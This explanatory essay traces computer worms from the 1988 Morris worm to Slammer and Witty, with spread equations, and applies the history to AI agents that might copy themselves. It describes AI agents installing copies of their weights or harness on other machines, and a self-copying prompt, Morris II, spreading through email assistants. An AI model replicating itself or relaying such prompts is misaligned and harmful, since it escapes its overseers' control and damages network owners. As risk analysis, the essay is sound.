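# Self-replicating software from the Morris worm to NotPetya, and what it implies for AI agents that can copy themselves

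## What is a worm, and why compare AI agents with one?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Worms are older than the web, and a few rank among the most expensive computer incidents on record. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the 2017 worm NotPetya caused about $10 billion in economic damage. NotPetya could not plan, learn from a failed attempt, or understand the businesses whose computers it disabled.

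That counts against the idea that a weak system can do only limited harm. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because it is reassuring. If it is true, people can learn from the limited failures of weak systems before stronger ones arrive. Worms may not refute it, though, since the world recovered from every one of them.

### Worms, viruses and the flaws they use

A school might have two hundred computers that all run the same file-sharing program. Each computer is a host, meaning a device on a network that a worm could infect. The printers and the television in the entrance hall are hosts too. The file-sharing program contains a mistake that makes it obey commands hidden in a certain kind of malformed message, no matter who sends it. This mistake is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its set-up that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed.

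An exploit is a message built to take advantage of the mistake. Halstead and Righetti point out that finding a vulnerability and writing a working exploit for it are separate jobs that need different skills. The school might run the flawed program for years before anybody does either. Once the vendor learns of the mistake, it can issue a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, but the patch protects only the computers where somebody installs it.

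Now a worm gets into one computer in the library. It sends the exploit to other machines on the network, and each machine it gets into receives a complete copy, which does the same. Suppose every new copy gets into two more computers. The school has one infected computer, then three, then seven, and after seven rounds every computer is infected. Some worms depend on a person opening an attachment, but this one spread without anyone clicking on anything. Whoever released it has done no work since the first infection.

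The worm's payload is whatever it does on a host besides spreading. It might encrypt the pupils' coursework or wipe the disks. It might also leave the files alone and wait for commands, making the school's computers part of a botnet, a set of infected devices that someone controls remotely, often to send spam or flood a website with requests.

The worm spread easily because the school had bought two hundred identical computers. A software monoculture is a population of computers that run the same software and so share its vulnerabilities. If half the classrooms had used a different file-sharing program, the exploit would have failed there. Large worms need much larger monocultures. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that works without any action by the victim, gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers, and is effective against more than ten million systems.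 A monoculture need not include every computer, though. The internet worm of November 1988 reached thousands of computers even though it could infect only two types of machine running one family of operating systems, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991).

People often call any such program a virus, but Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, distinguished worms from viruses. A worm runs independently and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until someone runs that program. At the school, a virus might sit inside the software for recording marks and do nothing until a teacher opened that software.

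The words "worm" and "virus" both came from science fiction. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) featured "tapeworms" that spread between machines, and researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto borrowed the name for programs they had built to do useful work across many computers. Because those worms were benign, some people argued that the destructive Morris worm of 1988 must be a virus. Spafford replied that intent and effect are hard to establish, and that a program should be named for how it spreads. His rule suits AI well, since a system might copy itself without anyone intending it to.

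### AI agents and the three ways they might spread

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that holds everything the model has learned and is usually many gigabytes in size. On its own, a model can't do anything to a computer beyond using its processor. To act, it needs a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

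An AI agent is a language model together with a harness, the program that connects the model to tools so that it can act on computers over many steps. Suppose the school's technician asks an agent why the printers on the second floor keep dropping off the network. The harness passes the question to the model, with a description of the commands available. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The model uses that output to write another command, and the loop continues until the model reports a cause or the technician stops it.

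Who can stop the agent depends largely on where the weights are stored. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so every step the school's agent takes involves a request that the developer can inspect, refuse or cut off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's servers, so the developer can't shut off a downloaded copy.

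A replicating agent is an AI agent that installs a working copy of itself on another machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the University of Toronto that works out its own way into each host. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) summarises, for business readers, research on self-replicating AI published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Copying is more complicated for an agent than for a worm because an agent has separable parts, and an attacker or the agent itself could move only some of them.

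The most complete method is to copy the weights along with everything else. At the school, that means sending many gigabytes to a computer with a graphics processor that can run the model at a useful speed, and perhaps only the machine in the design workshop has one. The copy running there does not depend on any outside company.

Or the harness might move while the model stays where it is. A harness is small enough that even the television in the entrance hall could hold one and send its questions to a model running somewhere else. The harness then depends on its connection to that model. A company that hosts the model can cut off access, but no company can do this if the model runs on another infected machine, as in the arrangement that Guan and colleagues tested.

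Text alone can also spread between AI agents. A self-copying prompt is text that makes an AI agent pass the same text on to other agents. If the teachers have AI assistants that read and answer their e-mail, someone can send a message containing text that makes an assistant repeat it in its replies. Other assistants read those replies and repeat the text in turn. No weights or harness have to be copied, because every teacher already has an assistant. IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate new kind of cyberattack* (2024) reported that Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton demonstrated a self-copying prompt and named it Morris II, after the worm of 1988.

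### The claim that capability limits harm

The claim examined here is that an AI system's capability limits the harm it can do when it fails, so the early failures of modest systems are safe to learn from. This makes a good deal of sense, because a system that loses track of its task after ten steps cannot carry out a plan that takes a thousand. If developers improve their systems gradually, the first failures will come from weak systems, and engineers can correct the fault before they build something stronger.

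An AI system is usually called *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its makers intended. An explanatory article, *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?*, describes this policy as trial and error, in which people learn from weaker misaligned systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones. According to the article, this probably won't be enough, because nobody knows how fast systems will gain capabilities or whether a remedy for a weak system will work on a strong one, and developers have no agreed way to hold one another to small steps. In a scenario on the blog Cold Takes, developers test their systems and react to early problems but still go wrong, because safety is hard to measure and competition pushes them on. The bleakest view is in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI.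 Its premise is that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal."

These objections are about moving from weak systems to strong ones. Worms are a reason to doubt a premise earlier in the argument, that a weak system's failures stay small.

A single copy of a worm does little harm because it spoils only one computer. The total harm is the harm per copy multiplied by the number of copies. The number of copies depends heavily on how many computers share the flaw, how the network connects them and how soon somebody installs the patch. These facts concern the network and the people who maintain it, so a thorough test of the worm in isolation would reveal none of them, even if it correctly found that the worm has very few abilities.

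Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote of self-replicating technologies in the magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that a bomb goes off once, whereas "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." Worms also fill a gap in arguments about AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that accounts of humans losing control of AI tend to focus on superintelligence without specifying how it would turn bad goals into large-scale damage. Self-copying through a shared flaw is a specific mechanism, and it has worked many times without any intelligence.

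The claim can guide decisions only if "capability" means what a developer can measure beforehand, which is the range of tasks a system manages, how long it can pursue a goal, and how well it copes with the unexpected. Worms score close to zero on these measures. A defender of the claim could reply that getting through a flaw and copying itself is also a capability, so the harm did stay within the worm's capability. But that makes the claim nearly empty. If "capability" includes whatever a program turns out to bring about in a particular network, the limit can be known only after the damage, and nobody could use it to decide which systems may safely fail.

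### Two readings of the same record

One can accept all of this and still find the history of worms encouraging, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil did in *Promise and Peril* (2000), his reply to Joy. He treated computer viruses, a term he used for self-replicating software generally, as a test case for dangerous technologies. He wrote that people had first feared that increasingly sophisticated viruses would destroy the networks that hosted them, but that an "immune system" had developed in response and largely worked. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and communication links, but gave no calculation for that figure.

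Kurzweil also foresaw the objection that software is not deadly, and thought it helped his case. He argued that because computer viruses seldom kill anyone, more people write them and society is fairly relaxed about defence, and that society would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill on a large scale. This is plausible, but a more intense response helps only if the first serious outbreak leaves time to mount it, and MIRI denies that advanced AI would leave that time.

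Joy did not disagree about software. He had worked on networks for 25 years and considered replication there a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. He feared replicators in the physical world. But taking down a network is more serious when a hospital depends on it.

Some security professionals now take a similarly calm view of AI-driven worms. Trevor Horwitz, head of information security at the vendor TrustNet, argued in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that they are a development of problems his colleagues already know. He added that real company networks are harder to spread through than a laboratory's because their settings are inconsistent and their machines are ageing. But ageing machines often go unpatched, which could help an intruder. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research,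 returned to Kurzweil's metaphor of an immune system. Kurzweil was describing defences that already existed, whereas Clark suggested that people may need to release new AI agents of their own to act as white blood cells. Spafford had warned in 1991 that terms borrowed from biology can take considerable effort to justify. His warning applies here because vendors and administrators have to do deliberately what a body does automatically.

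The same outbreaks also support a more alarmed reading. Halstead and Righetti judged that modest changes to the code of the worst worms of 2017 could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. They stress the uncertainty of this counterfactual estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the world avoided such damage partly because of how a few people happened to write their code. Other writers point to persistence. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on the observation that nobody has ever got rid of malicious software by pulling a plug. *Algorithmic perfection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, proposing that once a replicator reaches a certain density across many machines, its spread cannot be reversed, much as the rise of oxygen in the early atmosphere permanently displaced older forms of life. No one has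 measured such a threshold for software, and the record of past worms can show at most whether infections linger.

Both camps can agree that simple programs did far more damage than their abilities would suggest, and that the damage stopped short of catastrophe. They disagree about why it stopped. If people stopped the outbreaks by installing patches, the record is reassuring for as long as the same methods work against AI agents. The record is much less reassuring if the outbreaks ended because the worms could not change their approach, or because their authors made mistakes or chose to hold back, since a later system might not have those limits.

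## What did the Morris worm do in 1988?

Late in the afternoon of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began copying itself across the internet. By the next morning, people at many of the main research centres in the United States could hardly use their computers. The program had copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly, until they had little capacity left for other work. It contained no instruction to delete, alter or steal files.

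The internet then linked about 60,000 computers on more than 500 networks, most of them serving researchers, and nobody ran it as a whole. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress, investigated the outbreak and reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that each site was responsible for its own security and that the administrators were often researchers who did the job part-time.

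### The ways in

Morris gave the worm four ways to get into a machine. All were in place before its release, which makes it a fixed-exploit worm. If none worked on a host, the worm could not devise another.

Two methods relied on flaws in common programs. Sendmail, which delivered mail on many of these machines, had a testing mode in which the sender could address a message to a command instead of a person, and the machine would run the command. Spafford explained that vendors and administrators often left this mode on because mail settings were complicated. The other flaw was in finger, a service that gave out details such as a user's full name or telephone number. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the surplus overwrote the part of memory that determined what the program did next, which is called a buffer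 overflow. Morris's version of this attack worked only on VAX computers and crashed the service on Sun machines, though Spafford noted that writing a Sun version would have taken only hours.

The worm also exploited trust between machines. To save typing, users could list other computers from which they could log in without a password, and two machines often listed each other. So a copy of the worm read the list on its own machine and tried the computers named there. Many let it in as though it were the user, because the feature was working as designed.

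The worm's fourth method was guessing passwords. Each machine kept its users' passwords in scrambled form in a file that any user could read. The scrambling was supposed to be irreversible, but a program could scramble a guess the same way and check whether the result matched. The worm tried the account name, the account name backwards and the user's own names, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. Because people reuse passwords, one correct guess could also open the same person's accounts elsewhere.

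The worm copied itself to a new machine in two stages. It first sent a 99-line starter program as text, which the new machine compiled into runnable code. The starter then connected back to the machine it came from, identified itself with a one-time number, and fetched three files: a version of the worm for Sun computers, a version for VAX computers, and the text of the starter for use on the next victim. The new host tried one version and then, if necessary, the other. Whichever version ran loaded everything into memory and deleted the files from the disk, which left little for an administrator to find. The worm could not infect machines without a compiler, as the security researcher Hilarie Orman pointed out in *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003), though it could still try them repeatedly.

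### How copies without a payload overloaded machines

*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), an analysis based on reconstructions of the code, explains how the copies accumulated. Each copy kept a list of the machines it had infected and left those alone. But copies on different machines did not share their lists, so one copy could reinfect a machine that another had already infected. On a campus with a hundred infected machines, each could receive the worm again from the other ninety-nine. After twelve hours, a copy also erased its list and started again.

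Morris had anticipated the problem. A newly arrived copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, a random number determined which of the two would shut down. That should have kept the number of copies near one per machine. However, the copy due to shut down first tried the simple password guesses for every account and then part of its built-in list, so it did a lot of computing before it stopped.

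One copy in seven, at random, skipped the check for other copies and ran indefinitely. A copy also ran indefinitely if it hit an error during the check. These errors became more likely as a machine slowed down, because its copies began failing to connect to one another.

Suppose 28 new copies of the worm arrive on one machine every hour. This rate is hypothetical but plausible, since one computer at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours, or about 30 an hour. Four of the 28 skip the check for other copies and stay permanently. The other 24 make the check, and each time one copy begins its delayed exit. If an exit takes half an hour, about 12 copies are exiting at any moment, and one survivor remains. The machine is running 4 + 12 + 1 = 17 copies after one hour and 33 after five. If the machine becomes so slow that half of the checks fail,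 another 12 copies an hour become permanent, and the permanent total grows by 16 an hour instead of 4.

| Hours since the first infection | Copies if every copy checks | Copies if one in seven skips the check | Copies if, in addition, half the checks fail after hour five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 15 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 15 | 53 | 107 |

The last figure is in line with Orman, who wrote that a hundred or more copies could be running on a single machine. Administrators measured the strain by the average number of programs waiting for the processor. At night, this was usually below 10 on a machine linking a site to the internet. It reached 100 at the University of Utah within an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed when its average reached 68. Operating systems normally give lower priority to a program that has run for a long time, but the worm regained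 its priority by regularly restarting itself as a new process.

Spafford thought Morris had probably included the one-in-seven rule as a defence. Without it, an administrator could have run a fake copy that answered the check and made the real ones shut down. If that was the reason, the precaution led to the worm's detection. If Morris had chosen one in 700, permanent copies in the example would have arrived about once a day instead of four times an hour. The copies waiting to exit would still have slowed the machine, but administrators might have taken much longer to notice. Changing that one number would not have affected the program's capabilities in any way a developer could have tested beforehand.

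Spafford judged the worm's code mediocre, with functions that received the wrong number of arguments and routines that never ran. The best part was a password-scrambling routine nine times faster than the standard one, and he suspected that somebody else had written it. He thought a more experienced or less hurried author could have made the worm much more virulent. Computer experts quoted by GAO said that slight changes would have let it erase files, or stay hidden for weeks while altering data. None of these changes would have required a new way into a machine. The outbreak was mild partly because of what Morris left out, and his reasons are unclear. In 1988 Spafford concluded from the code that the worm was benign in intent, but in a later account he allowed that the lack of damage might have been an accident.

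### How far to trust the figures

Press accounts put the number of infected computers at about 6,000, a tenth of the internet, but nobody had counted them. GAO traced the figure to a reported estimate that 10 per cent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had the worm, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. That extrapolation is weak because the worm could run on only two kinds of computer, and some sites had many more of them than others. At the research institute SRI, between a third and a half of a group of more than 120 machines were infected. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempted infections in twelve hours, but none of the machines the worm attacked there was susceptible.

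A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines. His survey drew on more than one site, though the people who replied may not have been typical. Later writers have not settled the number. In his account, first published in 1989, Spafford put the share of computers infected at less than 5 per cent. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, his 2003 retrospective, changes this to "less than 10%" and gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000 machines. Orman wrote that the worm reached at least one computer in 20, or 5 per cent, which was Spafford's original upper limit. The evidence supports a figure in the low thousands, with 6,000 as a high estimate.

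The usual cost range, $100,000 to $10 million, came from the same Harvard researcher and is too wide to show much more than that the cost was uncertain. The lower end is probably too low, because two government laboratories alone gave GAO estimates totaling $172,500, mostly in staff time. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its losses at $72,500, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated $100,000. The upper end is harder to check, but it works out to about $1,700 for each of 6,000 machines, which isn't absurd if staff spent days on repairs. In 2003 Spafford contrasted later outbreaks that cost billions with "the few thousand dollars in damages caused by the Internet Worm." His figure is less than either laboratory's estimate, but the contrast holds for any figure in the range.

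### How people stopped it

Two administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed an unusual load on a machine soon after ten that night, Eastern time. By five the next morning, Berkeley's Computer Systems Research Group, which distributed the version of Unix the worm attacked, had a preliminary patch for sendmail. The group also suggested that sites rename their compilers so that the worm's starter program could not use them.

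Patching sendmail did not stop the worm, because it had other ways in. On Thursday afternoon, staff at Purdue University found the worm back on machines they had patched. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than twelve hours that this could happen, but had not publicised it. At about nine that evening, the Purdue group confirmed a much simpler remedy. The worm always tried to save its program under the same name in the same place, so an administrator could block it by creating a directory with that name there. Berkeley posted patches for both software flaws the same evening. GAO reported that most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, two days after the outbreak began.

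The outbreak might have ended sooner if the people fighting it had been able to reach one another. Orman considered the loss of e-mail the worm's most disruptive effect, and Spafford's chronology shows how it slowed the response. Morris had telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 on Thursday morning with brief instructions for stopping the worm, but the networks were so overloaded that it took well over 24 hours to get through. Spafford's machine at Purdue was too busy to show him a warning from Berkeley, and he mistook the problem for a hardware fault and asked for a restart. Just after eight that morning, Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out how the finger attack operated, but his colleagues did not read his message for more than twelve hours. The patches Berkeley sent that evening arrived corrupted. Many sites had also disconnected themselves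 to keep the worm out, so they could not receive the instructions for removing it.

About fifty people met officials of the National Computer Security Center on 8 November to review the incident. They concluded that the worm had ended quickly almost entirely because Unix experts knew one another, since no formal system existed for dealing with it. People found and repaired the flaws within days, which supports the encouraging reading of the history of worms, but the worm could not respond to their defenses. Creating a directory with a particular name protected a machine against every copy, because no copy could switch to a different name. Full recovery also took longer than a few days. Some sites stayed off the internet for over three weeks, and several vendors had reportedly not supplied patches after more than a month. Network monitors recorded the last infection attempts in early December.

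### A response team and a conviction

During the outbreak, users who detected the worm did not know whom to tell. The meeting on 8 November recommended a permanent crisis centre, but nobody set one up until after a second incident. On 29 November an intruder used an old flaw in file-transfer software to break into a machine on the unclassified military network, and officials cut that network's links to the research network. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then established the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. It was meant to be a central contact point for security emergencies, but only for those two networks. Spafford feared that other networks might form rival teams that were reluctant to share information.

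Prosecutors charged Morris under the federal computer fraud law, which GAO had described as untried in such cases. One provision made it a felony to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby cause losses of $1,000 or more within a year. According to Spafford, Morris did not deny writing and releasing the worm. His defence argued, among other things, that he had not intended any damage and that the losses fell below the legal threshold. The court in Syracuse, New York, found him guilty on 22 January 1990. The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *United States v. Morris*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Spafford gives the sentence as three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,500 fine, with no prison time. Morris later completed a doctorate at Harvard and joined the faculty at MIT. Fifteen years after the outbreak, he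 had not publicly explained his motives.

### What defenders did not change

Defenders fixed some of the weaknesses the worm had exposed. By 2003 every modern version of Unix could keep its scrambled passwords in a file that only administrators could read. Most organisations also had firewalls, which block unwanted network connections. Orman thought firewalls would have hampered the worm by preventing its starter program from connecting back for the remaining files. She gave the worm little credit for firewalls, because work on them had begun earlier and other attacks had done more to encourage it.

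The underlying faults persisted. Spafford reported in 2003 that buffer overflows accounted for more than a quarter of newly reported flaws, although programmers had known about them for decades. Orman counted at least 80 research papers on the problem since 1988. Vendors still shipped software with unnecessary services switched on because users found the settings hard to understand, the same reason they had once left sendmail's testing mode enabled. CERT often issued its warnings weeks or months after the same information had appeared on mailing lists, if it issued them at all. Spafford thought a single centre was the wrong lesson to draw from 1988, when many people working together had been more effective. The prosecution of Morris can't have deterred many others, because by Spafford's count courts had convicted fewer than a dozen people of crimes related to malicious software, despite tens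 of thousands of viruses and worms.

By 2003 the internet had become easier to attack in one respect, because the machines on it were much more alike. Spafford attributed the Morris worm's limited reach to the variety of operating systems in 1988. Yet his 1989 conclusion, which the retrospective reprints in full, advised against promoting incompatible software to prevent another worm. He reasoned that experts at different sites had been able to help one another partly because they worked on the same systems. When most machines run the same software, a worm can infect more of them, but defenders have only one problem to solve. This helps defenders only if the worm spreads slowly enough for them to solve it.

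## How fast can a very small program spread?

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). The program was 376 bytes long, about as many characters as a short paragraph. Its speed depended mainly on how quickly each infected machine tried new addresses and how many machines had the flaw it exploited. An equation also used for epidemics explains why.

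### The growth equation

Slammer found its victims by scanning, which means trying internet addresses at random. Most of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses led to nothing it could infect. Suppose 300,000 hosts have the flaw, or about one for every 14,300 addresses. If each infected host tries ten addresses a second, it makes 36,000 attempts an hour and finds about 2.5 vulnerable hosts. This rate is β (beta), the number of new infections that one infected host causes per hour while nearly all the other vulnerable hosts are still clean.

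Later in the outbreak, many of the vulnerable hosts that a copy finds already have the worm. Let N be the total number of vulnerable hosts and I the number infected so far. The share still available is 1 − I/N, so each infected host now causes β(1 − I/N) new infections an hour. Multiplying by the number of infected hosts gives the logistic equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

The left-hand side, dI/dt, is how fast the number of infected hosts is growing at time t. At the start, I is tiny compared with N, so the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the rate is close to βI. Growth in proportion to current size is exponential, so at this stage the number of infected hosts doubles every 0.69/β hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), which is about 17 minutes in the example. As I approaches N, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop because few uninfected hosts are left.

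Solving the equation for an outbreak that starts from one host gives these figures:

| Hours since release | Infected hosts | New infections per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 150 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 75 |
| 4 | 20,500 | 800 |
| 5 | 142,000 | 3,100 |
| 6 | 275,000 | 960 |
| 7 | 298,000 | 90 |

In the row for hour five, nearly half of the vulnerable hosts are infected, so each copy finds about 1.3 new victims an hour instead of 2.5. Together, the 142,000 copies find about 187,000 an hour, or 3,100 a minute. The worm has reached less than 1% of vulnerable hosts after three hours, when an administrator might not have noticed it, and more than 90% after six.

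*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) simulated a worm with the same scanning rate and number of vulnerable hosts. The results matched the equation with a β of 2.6.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

The logistic equation assumes that an infected host stays infected. In practice people restart machines, clean them or disconnect them. If a fraction γ (gamma) of the infected hosts drops out each hour, the equation needs another term:

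dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

An infected host now spreads the worm for 1/γ hours on average. The average number of new infections it causes in that time is the reproduction number, R = (β/γ)(1 − I/N). Substituting R into the equation gives dI/dt = γI(R − 1). Since γI is positive, the outbreak grows if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one.

If people in the example take ten hours on average to deal with an infected machine, R starts at 2.5 × 10 = 25. To stop the outbreak by cleaning alone, they would have to cut that average to less than 24 minutes. Patching half of the machines in advance would only reduce R to 12.5, and preventing an outbreak would require patching more than 96 per cent of them. A response that would look thorough by most standards can therefore leave R well above one.

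In the equation, a cleaned host becomes vulnerable again. This was true of Code Red, a 2001 worm that existed only in a computer's memory. Restarting the computer removed the worm but left the flaw, and on the worst day the worm reinfected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

### Code Red and the problem of counting

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft issued a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because every copy mistakenly started its random-number generator from the same value. All the copies therefore tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly reached machines that earlier copies had already tried. On 19 July somebody released an almost identical version that corrected this mistake, and it infected more than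 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

That count comes from Moore and Shannon (2001), *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*. They relied mainly on a network telescope, a block of addresses that almost nobody uses. Theirs covered one in 256 of all internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that tries several is probably scanning. The researchers recorded when each computer first did so. Their count at any moment was a lower bound, because a computer could scan for a while before trying one of their addresses.

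The number of infected hosts grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30 Universal Time, and the rate peaked at over 2,000 new hosts a minute. Growth was already slowing when the worm stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed. Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic equation to scanning data from another site and obtained a β of 1.8 an hour, implying a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues later reported a doubling time of 37 minutes. At either rate, people would have had a few hours to notice the outbreak before it reached most of its victims.

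Counts over longer periods are much less reliable. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy recorded two million infected addresses between 2 and 16 August, but never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes. Many internet providers gave a home computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Routers that let several computers share one address caused undercounting. Headline totals for a worm therefore need to be given with the period they cover.

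The model can also lead to wrong conclusions. When Code Red resumed on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues found that β had fallen to 0.7. They inferred that people had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers in the eleven days between outbreaks. But Moore and colleagues tested random samples of the machines infected in July and found that only 32 per cent had the patch before the worm returned, rising to 64 per cent afterwards. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, more than three-quarters of the July total. The survey is better evidence because Moore and colleagues tested the machines directly, whereas the worm could have spread more slowly for reasons other than patching.

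### A prediction that worms would outrun people

Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that a worm could spread much faster than Code Red. Most of an outbreak's duration is the early stage, when few hosts are infected. In the table above, starting on 20,000 hosts instead of one would save four hours. A worm's author could make such a start possible by identifying likely targets in advance, and could also make copies scan faster and less often scan the same addresses. In the researchers' simulation, a worm with all these advantages infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable hosts in about 15 minutes. The researchers calculated that a worm with a complete list of targets might need less than 30 seconds.

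People could not respond effectively on that timescale. Specialists at the time identified new worms mostly by discussing them on a few mailing lists, which took hours at best. The researchers concluded that software would have to detect and block fast worms automatically. They proposed a public body to develop such defences, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but did not settle who would control the blocking software or who would be liable if it blocked the wrong traffic.

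The 30-second figure was the weakest part of the argument. It assumed that copies of the worm would not interfere with one another, and the researchers conceded that such interference was hard to analyse. Slammer tested that assumption the following January.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which a patch already existed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds in the early minutes. Code Red infections had taken more than a hundred times as long to double, though both worms targeted random addresses.

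The difference came from how each worm delivered itself. A copy of Code Red had to open a connection and wait for the other machine to answer before it could send its roughly 4,000 bytes. Most addresses never answered, so even with about a hundred attempts running in parallel, an infected host spent most of its time waiting and sent only about 11 probes a second. Engineers call such a program latency-limited because network delays limit its speed.

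Slammer fit in a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. The packet was 404 bytes including its addressing information, and receiving it was enough to infect a vulnerable machine. Each copy could therefore send packets continuously without waiting for replies, limited only by bandwidth, the amount of data its connection could carry. Early on, infected machines averaged about 4,000 packets a second, and the fastest that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000.

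The growth equation predicts a doubling time close to the measured 8.5 seconds. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and regarded this as a lower bound. If 75,000 hosts were vulnerable and each infected host scanned 4,000 addresses a second, β was 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or about 0.07 a second, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. A vulnerable population of about 88,000 would give the measured time. To push the reproduction number below one, people would have had to disconnect each infected machine within about 12 seconds on average.

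Slammer's own traffic then began to slow its spread. After about three minutes, the worm was sending 55 million scans a second across the whole internet, and the total stopped rising. At the early average rate per host, 75,000 hosts would have sent 300 million a second, but copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had failed under the load. A new infection added little to the total because its packets displaced those of other copies. In the equation, β fell as I rose instead of staying constant, so growth levelled off earlier than the logistic curve predicts.

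The slowdown saved few machines. At 55 million scans a second, a given address received a packet about every 78 seconds on average, so most of the remaining vulnerable hosts would be infected within a few minutes. The worm's author made mistakes in the random-number generator that confined each copy to part of the address range, but different copies covered different parts, and together they could reach nearly every address.

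Many sites started blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came far too late to reduce the number of infections. Slammer was unusually easy to block because its packets all went to one port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few essential services used. If Slammer had spread through the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Slammer had no destructive payload, so the damage came from the copying, as with the Morris worm. Its traffic cut off whole sites and disrupted cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre.

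Moore and colleagues considered Slammer the first real demonstration of the high-speed worms that Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had predicted. Those three also helped write the Slammer study, so they were judging their own forecast, but the measurements support their main claim that a worm could spread very fast. Slammer did so without a prepared list of targets. However, it took ten minutes, far longer than the 30 seconds in their forecast, and the congestion showed that its copies interfered with one another enough to matter.

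### Witty and the loss of safety in small numbers

A worm finds victims more slowly if few machines have the flaw, so users of less common software had reason to feel fairly safe. Slammer scanned so fast that this protection became much weaker. Moore and colleagues estimated that a similar worm could infect a population of 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour.

The Witty worm confirmed this in March 2004. It attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable, and the worm reached most of them in 45 minutes. Its code took up 637 bytes, and like Slammer it needed only one packet to infect a machine. At the outbreak's peak, infected hosts each sent an average of 970 packets a second, which implies a doubling time of roughly four minutes by the same arithmetic as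 before.

Witty also seems to have had the kind of head start that Staniford and colleagues had described. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds, far too many for random scanning to have found. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, worked out the sequence of random numbers behind the worm's packets and found that its scanning could never reach about 10 per cent of internet addresses. Yet twelve hosts at such addresses were infected within the first ten seconds, so the worm's author had very probably supplied a list of targets. The reconstruction also showed that the telescope's connection had filled up during the outbreak, and that it missed nearly 30 per cent of the traffic.

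Unlike Slammer, Witty destroyed data. After every 20,000 packets it tried to overwrite a random part of a disk, which eventually crashed the machine. Disabling hosts lowers a worm's reproduction number, because each host has less time to infect others, but Witty's hosts failed too slowly for this to matter. Half of them were still active after twelve hours, long after the worm had run out of new victims.

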